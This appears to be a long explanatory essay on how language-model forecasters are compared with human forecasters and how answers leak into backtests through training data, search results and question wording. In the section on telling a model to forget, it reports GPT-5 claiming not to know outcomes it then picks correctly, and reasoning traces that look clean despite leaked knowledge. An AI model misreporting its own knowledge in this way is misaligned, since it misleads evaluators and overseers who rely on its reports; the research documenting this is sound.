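Even an ideal next-token predictor with an unambiguous prompt would have learned only how the world worked before its cutoff. If only the mix of questions p(x) changes afterwards (covariate shift), the model can still forecast accurately as long as its training data covered such questions well. For example, one year might bring many more questions about shipping disruptions, while the disruptions still have their usual effects.

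Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of each outcome given the evidence. The House's new rule on removing its Speaker caused such a shift. A model that had perfectly learned the old relation between party discontent and the chance of a vote would have misjudged that chance by exactly as much as the rule changed it.

Standard learning theory offers no protection against concept shift. Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, explain that its usual guarantees assume a single fixed distribution for training and use. They work on an alternative called prospective learning, which scores a learner on its future errors. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025) writes the loss at time t as

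Σ w(s − t) ℓ(h(x_s, s), y_s), summed over all later times s > t.

Here x_s is the evidence at time s, y_s is the outcome, ℓ is the penalty for an error, and the weights w set how much the near and distant future count. The prediction rule h takes s as an input, so its answer to the same question can change with the date.

In one of Bai and colleagues' test problems, the task is to label numbers as positive or negative. For ten time steps the correct label is the number's true sign, for the next ten it is the opposite, and so on. A learner that ignores time sees every number with both labels about equally often, so it can do no better than chance in the long run. A learner given the time as sine and cosine waves learned the alternation and predicted future labels well. In a second problem, the boundary between the two labels moved steadily in one direction. The best learner on that problem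 was given powers of the time (t, t², t³ and so on), but it did badly on the alternating problem.

Success thus depended on a suitable assumption about how things change. The theoretical guarantee that Bai and colleagues build on similarly assumes a finite family of possible processes, and nobody can list that family for politics or war. Language models can learn past trends from the dates in their training text, but the text can't show which trends will continue after the cutoff.

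A model can still score above chance if enough of the old regularities persist. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (*Reading or Remembering?*, 2026) asked models about economic growth at past dates, giving them only the date. Some of the models had trained only on text from before a fixed date and could not have known the answers. They still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, by relying on general expectations about dates and eras.

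Nor does a good score show that a model has noticed a change. Suppose a certain kind of event happened 10% of the time before the cutoff and happens 20% of the time afterwards. By the formula for the expected Brier score, a model that keeps answering 10% scores

(0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17.

A forecaster who knows the new rate scores 0.16. The model misses that the risk has doubled, which makes its score 0.01 worse than that forecaster's. Its score has worsened by 0.08 since the cutoff, from 0.09 to 0.17, but 0.07 of that is because the event is now harder for everyone to predict. The declines in accuracy that researchers have measured after the cutoff therefore don't directly show how outdated a model's knowledge is.

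The gap of 0.01 would reach twice its standard error with about 250 independent questions of this kind. The second of the two tournaments that introduced the forecasting argument had 31 questions. On 31 questions like these, the outdated model would have about a 23% chance of getting a better score than the forecaster who knew the new rate.

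## Forecasts made before the outcome existed

Live tests of language models began in 2023 with one chatbot answering 23 questions. By the summer of 2026, 274 automated forecasters were competing in one Metaculus tournament, and a team of the best ten was about as accurate as a team of professional human forecasters. The early tests were too small to support some of the conclusions people drew from them, and the later ones mostly tested elaborate systems built around language models.

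### GPT-4 against the Metaculus crowd

Schoenegger and Park ran GPT-4 by hand through its web interface, with a separate chat for each question. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked it to weigh the reasons for and against, consider similar past events and give a probability. GPT-4 had no search tool, only the background text and resolution criteria from Metaculus and, on some questions, the crowd's median forecast. The researchers submitted GPT-4's first answer and never updated it, because a person would have had to decide when to ask again and what news to supply.

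GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20, and the crowd's was 0.07. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. It was on the right side of 50% on 22 of them, and GPT-4 was on 16. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two forecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.003, far below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so luck is a poor explanation for the crowd's lead.

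GPT-4 scored better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Schoenegger and Park concluded that the model "did not even outperform" the constant forecast. That conclusion is a little harsh, because 23 questions were too few to tell whether the lead was real. GPT-4's scores varied so much between questions that it would have taken some 50 or 60 questions for a lead of about 0.05 to reach twice its standard error.

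The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 kept its forecasts too close to 50%, which its fine-tuning on human preferences might have taught it to do. Its forecasts were slightless less spread out than the crowd's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.47). Including the crowd's median in the prompt made no significant difference to its accuracy either (p = 0.085), though each group had so few questions that the test could only have detected a very large difference.

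### A crowd of twelve models

GPT-4 was a single forecaster compared with the median forecast of dozens of people. Such a median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because their errors partly cancel out. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore assembled a crowd of twelve models for Metaculus's next suitable tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They asked each model 31 yes-or-no questions, three times each, within 48 hours of the question's opening, and took the median answer to each question. The models ranged from GPT-4 to small ones with seven billion parameters, and three of them could search the web.

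The models' median forecast scored 0.20, significantly better than 0.25 (p = 0.026). The human crowd scored 0.19, which was not significantly different from the models' score (p = 0.85).

The gap narrowed mainly because the human score worsened from 0.07 in the first tournament to 0.19 in the second. The models' 0.20 was no better than GPT-4 had scored on its own in the first tournament, so the result is weak evidence that models are catching up with people. The second set of questions may have been harder to forecast. Whatever the reason, the human crowd scored only 0.06 better than a constant forecast of 50%, which left little room for a gap between people and models to appear.

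A non-significant difference doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. The researchers therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a true difference larger than a chosen margin. They had not planned this test before seeing the data. The models passed with a margin of 0.081 in either direction. The researchers call this margin "quite wide", and even answering 50% to every question would have given a score within 0.081 of the human crowd's.

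The individual scores are only weak evidence for combining models. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both crowds. Only GPT-4, its version with web search and Google's Bard did better than the median forecast of all twelve, and the worst model, Cohere's Coral, scored 0.38. Coral was the only model whose score differed significantly from any of the others, so the order of the rest may be due to chance. The models also leaned towards Yes, with an average forecast of 57% when only 45% of the questions resolved Yes.

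In a second study, the researchers tested whether models can make good use of human forecasts. GPT-4 and Claude 2 first answered the same 31 questions on their own, then were shown the crowd's median forecast and invited to revise their answers. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first answer with the crowd's median would have scored slightly better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, so the models' reasoning about how far to revise added nothing beyond what a simple average could do.

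The paper reports that the formula's advantage was significant for both models (p = 0.011 and p = 0.001). These tests treat three runs on each of the 31 questions as 93 separate observations. Runs on the same question share an outcome and a crowd forecast, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate.

### How ForecastBench compares people and models

Both experiments ended with their tournaments. Karger and colleagues' ForecastBench, operated by the Forecasting Research Institute, runs continuously and has far more questions. Each round has 500, half of them market questions and half dataset questions. On the main leaderboard, teams may use any method, including search tools, fine-tuning and several models at once.

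New entries appear on that leaderboard 50 days after their first forecasts, when enough questions have resolved for the ranking to be fairly stable. A preliminary leaderboard lists an entry once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, much earlier than the latest models made theirs. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds point out in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the two groups answered no questions in common. The leaderboard therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions.

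As a simplified example of such an adjustment, suppose the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.030 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the same older model by 0.025 on the 2026 questions. The adjustment then places the new model 0.005 behind the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question. This works only if the older model was equally good on both sets. If its knowledge was out of date by 2026, its poor scores would make the later questions look harder than they were, and the new model would get too much credit. The real calculation combines many forecasters and questions, but it also depends on something staying constant between 2024 and now.

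### Likely parity in July 2026

In January 2026, the superforecasters still led the leaderboard by 0.017. A preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from the forecasting company Cassi were tied for second place. Bastani and colleagues estimated that 0.017 was about a year's progress, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had scored 0.117 and Grok 4.20 had scored 0.102 a year later. Extending the trend, they projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Separate trends gave June 2026 for dataset questions and August for market questions. These dates are inconsistent, since a system that had matched the superforecasters on both types of question by August would also have matched them overall, which suggests how rough such extrapolations are.

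AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, they matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, several were also statistically indistinguishable from them overall. The institute tested each of these systems against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

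Cassi's result would be fairly common if its system and the superforecasters were equally good, and unsurprising if either were slightly better. The other three p-values are less compatible with equal skill, though none is low enough to rule it out.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named AI system had done before. The institute considers this the more important result, because dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do quickly and without tiring. Market questions more often concern one-off events. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

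The institute cautioned that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. The intervals around many of the scores also overlap so much that the results support parity better than AI superiority. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, with updated dataset questions and a new type answered with a range of values instead of one probability. As of early December, it does not seem to have published results from that round.

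### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in people remaining better forecasters than machines, but its objections are specific enough to check. The three main ones concern the age of the human forecasts, the conditions under which people made them, and the questions.

The human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems have been improving ever since. The institute concedes this, but it is less clear how much it matters. Superforecasters probably haven't become much better at forecasting in two years, unless AI tools have helped them. The age of their forecasts is mainly a problem because it makes the comparison with AI systems depend heavily on the difficulty adjustment.

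The superforecasters in that round also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment normally has them discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives, and it cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. This is a good reason to think ForecastBench understates what superforecasters can do. Taking the median of their forecasts captures some of the benefit of having a group, but forecasters working alone can't alert each other to articles they missed.

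Good Judgment complains that even many market questions are narrow, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these from a sports database or a temperature record, and they have little in common with the novel geopolitical problems that Good Judgment's clients bring to it. This doesn't contradict the finding of parity, but a system can match superforecasters on such questions and still be worse at advising a government on an unfamiliar crisis. Separately, Good Judgment suspects that some systems get much of their accuracy from market prices.

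The company's evidence for human superiority is thin. It reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but gives no figures and admits that the sample is small. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, where an AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at times below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters were right. But the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, and a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, barely worse than the zero for a 100% forecast. The test was also a backtest, although the newspaper took steps to keep later information from the system.

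### Metaculus's tournaments for bots

Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid two of these problems. Its FutureEval series, which began in 2024, compares AI systems, or "bots", with Pro Forecasters who answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus selects these forecasters for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They can see one another's forecasts and discuss them.

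The best-documented season is Spring 2026, which *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes. Metaculus had 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, mostly with yes-or-no or numeric answers, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of these. They had three days for each question, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' answers. The later window may have given the bots slightly fresher news, since a Pro who answered on the first day and never updated would have missed the next two days of news.

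To choose a bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros had not answered and took the top ten. A bot that was merely lucky on the shared questions therefore couldn't get onto the team that way. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and calculated a head-to-head score for every shared question:

100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If the Pros gave 75% to an event, the bots gave 60%, and the event happened, the bots scored 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

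| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

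The last column converts the average score into a typical ratio of probabilities. For a year the bots showed no sign of catching up, and their worst result came in the second quarter of 2025, when Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead. By the next comparison, in Spring 2026, the gap had almost disappeared. The bots' score rose by nearly 19 points, about four times the standard error of the change, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. Easier questions wouldn't explain the rise either, because the Pros answered the same ones.

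In the latest result, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros won again, but by only 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935). This p-value is much higher than the 0.247 for Spring 2026, partly because the spring figure was one-sided. The two-sided equivalent would have been about 0.49.

A p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the table. The summer result therefore rules out a deficit like the one in 2025, but not a true lead of five points for either team. The p-value doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the two teams are equal. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result but less precise, and the improvement between the two seasons could easily be noise (p = 0.784).

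Average scores can also hide differences. In Spring 2026 the average scores of the Pros and the bots were too close to show which team was better, but the Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, the probability of a split at least that uneven would have been about 1%. The averages were close because the bots tended to win by larger margins than the Pros did.

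The bots also outscored the Pros by 3.5 points on numeric questions, but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises against relying on them. But the pattern resembles ForecastBench's, where AI systems caught up on questions about data series before they did on market questions.

Individual Pros remained hard to beat. In a combined spring ranking of people and bots on the shared questions, Pros took nine of the top ten places. By summer they held six, including the first four. Combining bots helped less than the experiment with twelve models might suggest. In Spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, Wilson reports, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Averaging removes errors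 that differ between forecasters, but it can't make up for a majority of weak forecasters.

Good Judgment cited the Metaculus tournaments in support of its position because the Pros had led "by a large margin" in all of them. That was a fair description of most earlier seasons, but not of either season in 2026. Good Judgment's concern about the questions still applies. It considers the long process of revising a forecast essential, and these tournaments don't test that process because their questions resolve within months and the Pros forecast in a three-day window.

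### People and bots in the Metaculus Cups

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, but they can't win prizes. Each season has about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. In the Spring 2026 Cup, people finished first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Given how much luck such contests involve, Alexander judged people and AI systems to be in "a statistical dead heat".

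Bots were doing better still in the Summer 2026 Cup as of 20 August, according to standings published in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, two people followed with 621 and 588, and the bots cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth. Bots held five of the top ten places. These were interim standings, so the final order may have been different. De Neufville works with Preseen, which gives him a stake in the subject, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Metaculus lists the Fall 2026 Cup as running until 1 January 2027, so it has no winner yet.

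A single Cup is weak evidence about any one entrant, because even a perfect forecaster can easily lose a tournament of that length. With over a dozen strong entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Repeated strong results from the same entrant are stronger evidence. Cassi had the top AI system on ForecastBench in July, came sixth in the Spring 2026 bot tournament and was fourth in the Summer Cup standings. Preseen's two bots finished second and fifth in the same bot tournament, and the company came third in the Spring Cup. Luck on one set of questions wouldn't carry over to the others, except where the tournaments shared questions.

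### Models and the systems around them

None of these forecasters could have recalled the outcomes from training, even if a developer had misstated a model's cutoff. The accuracy of the 2026 systems must have had another source, and the language model is only one possibility.

In 2023, GPT-4 was used almost as a bare model, giving one answer to one prompt with some background text. Today's best entrants are much more elaborate. Among the leading ForecastBench entries in January 2026, xAI's was the simplest. As Bastani and colleagues describe it, Grok received the question and tools for searching the web and the social network X and running Python code, and the team averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi's system broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information on them and filtered the results. Several models then made forecasts, and another model reviewed their reasoning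 to produce the final one. On market questions, the system also compared its forecast with the market price.

GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring 2026 bot tournament, ran several news and research services in parallel, according to its maker. It also took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question, for a model to read. Builders may change their bots during a season, for example by switching to a newer model, so a final score can cover several versions of a bot and may not reflect the performance of any single model.

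Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots in Spring 2026, all with the same prompt and most differing only in the model, which allows a cleaner comparison. The best of its simple bots came second out of 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th out of 173 in Spring 2026. Metaculus attributes the decline to better engineering by competitors, though some of it may instead reflect their newer models. Metaculus's best bot in Spring 2026 used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed builders who answered its survey used GPT-5.4.

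The model also matters. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, with one version set to reason longer before answering. That version scored higher in all eight pairs. If both versions had been equally good, the probability of this would have been 0.4%, although the pairs weren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 on a scale where zero is the average bot. Both versions in each pair had the same prompt, so it is hard to attribute the gain to better instructions. But these bots typically read a summary of current news before answering, and submitted a combination of five forecasts, so their scores don't show how well the models would have forecast using only what they had learned in training.

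## How answers leak into tests on past questions

Live tournaments take months to produce scores, which is too long for a developer comparing two versions of a model. Researchers therefore typically use backtests, which test models on past questions. But the outcome of a past question may already be on thousands of web pages, so researchers have to check that it wasn't in the model's training data or search results.

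Temporal leakage is any route by which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the later information is in the material given to the model, from parametric leakage, where the model learned the outcome in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds that even without either kind of leakage, a forecaster can sometimes work out the answer from knowing that it is being tested on past questions.

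### Questions that reveal their own answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not yet have resolved as Yes. A forecaster who knows it is 2025 and that the question has resolved can answer No with certainty, without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage.

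This leak can occur whenever a question can resolve early with one answer but must wait for a deadline to resolve with the other. In 2024, Danny Halawi and co-authors published a dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. It included questions with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved by January 2024 if the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions had this fault, as did at least 10% of those in another dataset, PROPHET. If a model would otherwise have answered 50% to these questions, exploiting the fault would improve its average Brier score by about 0.01 on the first dataset and 0.025 on the second. These gains are too small to make a poor forecaster good, but the superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench in January 2026 was only 0.017.

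The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This leaves fewer questions and removes those with the most distant deadlines.

### Questions written from later news

Good questions are already scarce. Many on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, are about trivial matters, such as whether the question's author will lift weights that day. Some researchers have therefore had language models write questions from news articles published after the supposed forecast date. In one such dataset, by Hui Dai and co-authors, a question is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero. But someone who knows that the question was written from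 a news article will answer Yes, because the article would probably not have mentioned the trash can unless a body had been found in it.

To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the dataset's earlier questions and tested it on the later ones without access to news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where giving the same answer every time would have got 50%. On questions with four options, its accuracy was up to 80%, where guessing would get 25%. On yes-or-no questions that people wrote before the events, the same kind of classifier got only 55% right for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold. Such a weak model is unlikely to have been forecasting usefully, so most of its accuracy on the news-based questions probably came from their wording.

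Researchers can add copies of the questions, altered slightly so that they resolve the other way, but these copies are still too specific. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Dai and co-authors' questions are ones nobody would have asked in advance, although they admit this is subjective. Using a newer model and better prompts to write the questions reduced DeBERTa's accuracy on the four-option type to 55%, which is still more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

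Neither change restores the missing questions. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a model that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue later that year. A forecaster in 2024 could easily have been asked that question and got it badly wrong.

### Search results from after the forecast date

If a model can search the web during a backtest, researchers usually restrict the results to pages from before the forecast date, but these restrictions are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages dated January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but contained news of the prize.

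El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and collected about 100 pages for each from Google, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They used a language model to grade each page for information from after that date, and a third of the pages contained some. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong clue to the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page revealed it outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

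Several of the leaks came from questions about North Korean missile tests and membership of NATO:

- A missile database first published in 2017 appeared in results limited to 2021, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.
- An article from 2016 was itself harmless, but a "related articles" box on the page described a launch in December 2023.
- A page supposedly last updated in 2020 contained the news that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

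An event's absence from a search result can also be a clue to the answer. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that included no war.

El Lahib and colleagues then used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search results and 0.242 with only clean pages, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With only the pages that contained strong clues or the answer, the score fell to 0.108. This result is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and the model saw no clean pages alongside the leaky ones. Still, it shows that leaks can make a forecaster with almost no skill on these questions look excellent.

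Removing the leaky pages afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because a filter will miss some of them. Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also make the test too easy, because removing an updated page also hides its original version, which might have misled the forecaster. Limiting the search to news sites and other sources with reliable dates is safer, but it leaves out much of what a forecaster would have read.

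The most reliable approach is to save the pages before the outcome is known, as Tao and colleagues did for ForecastGym. This can't help with questions from years ago unless someone happened to save the right pages at the time. The ranking of saved pages can also leak answers. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. An older or simpler search algorithm would avoid this but give worse results.

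### Inexact training cutoffs

A model without search may still have learned the outcome in training. Using only questions that resolved after the model's stated cutoff doesn't fully rule this out, because training data can extend past that date, as it does for Claude Haiku 4.5. The date may also cover only pretraining, with fine-tuning data collected later.

Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated training cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was not officially announced until 8 November, so the model may have trained on text from after its stated cutoff. It may also have guessed, since newspapers had reported in October that a meeting was planned.

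A stricter rule is to use only questions that resolved after the model was released. A margin of a few months after the stated cutoff is probably enough in practice. Both rules reduce the number of usable questions, and they differ less when the model is released soon after its cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, so by early December the stricter rule left only questions that had resolved in the previous three months. These can only test forecasts over short periods, and a model that is good at those may not be good at longer ones.

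Researchers can also measure where a model's knowledge ends. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. Claude Sonnet 4's answers worsened for events from February 2023 and again for events from December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. The answers of gpt-oss-120b worsened only once, for events from September 2023, months before OpenAI's stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) had traced such mismatches partly to the large amount of old text in new web crawls and to faulty removal of duplicates.

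A model may still have learned some outcomes from the months after its knowledge starts to thin out, so those months are not necessarily safe to test on. The measured cutoff also depends on the subject. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Meta's Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing after mid-2021, whereas Pęzik and colleagues, using news questions, put its cutoff at about October 2023. A backtest of election questions therefore needs a cutoff measured on political news.

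### Telling a model to forget

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly prevents leakage. They tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions, some from before all the models' cutoffs and some from after. The models scored much better on the older questions, averaging 0.11 against 0.24 (lower is better). Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed only 48% of the gap in their scores.

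Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations free of later information 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than the other models, yet the gap between their scores on old and new questions was larger.

Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5. They gave it multiple-choice questions and asked it to say whether it already knew each outcome or was predicting it. When they told it to answer as if it were the month before, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the exact figure, 55.51, as its prediction. It could have picked one correct answer from four options by luck, but its supposed predictions were right 82% of the time for periods its training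 covered, while its overall accuracy for later periods was only 39%.

### Recency and leakage

A model can also do better on older questions legitimately, because its knowledge of the world is less out of date for them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) divides a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. Skill is the forecasting ability that researchers want to measure. Recency is legitimate knowledge of the period around the training cutoff. A model whose training data ends in September 2024 has current knowledge to use in forecasting October 2024, but much of that knowledge will be out of date a year later. Leakage is information about the outcomes themselves.

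The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, researchers suspect that it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie tried the same comparison where there should have been nothing to remember. They took market questions from ForecastBench's archive and, for each of five leading models, kept only those that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They then split these by date into an earlier and a later half. For each question, they calculated how far the model beat the crowd:

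(c − o)² − (f − o)²,

where c is the crowd's forecast, f is the model's and o is the outcome.

Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual check would have concluded that all four had leakage. The exception, MiniMax-M3, had a late cutoff that left only a few months of questions. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those same months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The gaps therefore seem to depend on the length of the period the questions cover, as expected if the models' knowledge gradually goes out of date.

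Zhang and Stadie also take this as evidence that the stated cutoffs were accurate, which is less convincing. The gap would also have shrunk if GPT-5's training data had run a few months past September 2024, because any outcomes leaked from those months would have come before the restricted test began in March 2026.

### Why scores alone can't identify leakage

The problem goes deeper than one unreliable check. Let g be the time from the model's cutoff to the question's resolution, so that g is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. The observed average Brier score is

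m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g),

where m₀(g) is the honest score, meaning what the model would have scored using only legitimate information, and L(g) is the improvement due to leakage. Leakage can't be negative on average in this model, and it is zero after the cutoff.

Suppose a model averages 0.12, where lower is better, on questions from before its training cutoff. There might be no leakage, or the model might have scored 0.20 without leakage, which lowered its score by 0.08. The forecasts and outcomes would be the same in both cases, so testing more questions would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't show how much leakage had lowered it.

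A model's score on questions from after its training cutoff is free of leakage. But the leakage-free score can rise or fall with how recent the questions are, so it may have been different for questions from before the cutoff. Equal scores before and after the cutoff therefore don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. If the older questions were harder for the model, leakage could have made up the difference.

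Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, the average inflation could be anything from 0 to 1 − m, or 0.88 in this example. The upper end is unrealistic because it requires the honest forecasts to be completely certain and always wrong. If they were at least as good as answering 50% every time, the inflation would be at most 0.13, but the forecaster could still be anything from excellent to completely ignorant.

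### How much a partial memory helps

Leakage doesn't require a model to have memorised the outcome. It may have read an article about the consequences, or absorbed a vague association. Let h be the model's honest forecast and w the share of the answer it has absorbed, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast that share of the way from h to the outcome:

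f = (1 − w)h + wo.

Subtracting o from both sides gives

f − o = (1 − w)(h − o).

The square of the left side is the model's actual Brier score. If b = (h − o)² is its honest score, the actual score is therefore (1 − w)²b, and the inflation is the difference between them:

b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²).

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without leaked information and the event happens, so b is 0.36. If the leaked answer gets half the weight (w = 0.5), the model forecasts 0.7 and scores 0.09, which is 75% less error. With w = 0.3, the error would still fall by 51%.

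The inflation also depends on b. If the forecast without leakage had been 0.9, b would be 0.01 and the same half-memory would improve the score by only 0.0075. Leakage therefore improves the score most on outcomes to which the model would otherwise have given a low probability, where a good forecast also looks most impressive.

The formula assumes that leaked information never misleads, but a model might remember an early report that turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, the assumption is hard to violate on any single question, because every forecast between h and o corresponds to some value of w. So testing the formula requires an estimate of w that doesn't come from the inflation.

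Zhang and Stadie planted leakage deliberately. They fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model on the same background text and on news-style documents about forecasting questions. One copy's documents included the outcomes. The other copy trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so both gained the same recent background. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents to each of 988 questions.

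On questions with no documents, the copies' Brier scores were nearly the same. The leaky copy scored about 0.01 better after one document, 0.04 better after 16 and 0.063 better after 64. The researchers estimated w from how far the leaky copy's probabilities moved, and used the formula to predict the inflation for five levels of difficulty at each of the two highest document counts. Seven of the ten predictions fell within the 95% intervals of the measured values. The largest misses were on the hardest questions, where the formula predicted too much inflation because the model had learned less of the answer.

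### Two ways to measure leakage

Since scores alone aren't enough, measuring leakage requires some outside reference. One option is the cutoff date. Recency should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the model's average error suddenly jumps there, the size of the jump estimates the leakage just before it:

J = m(just after the cutoff) − m(just before it) = L(just before it).

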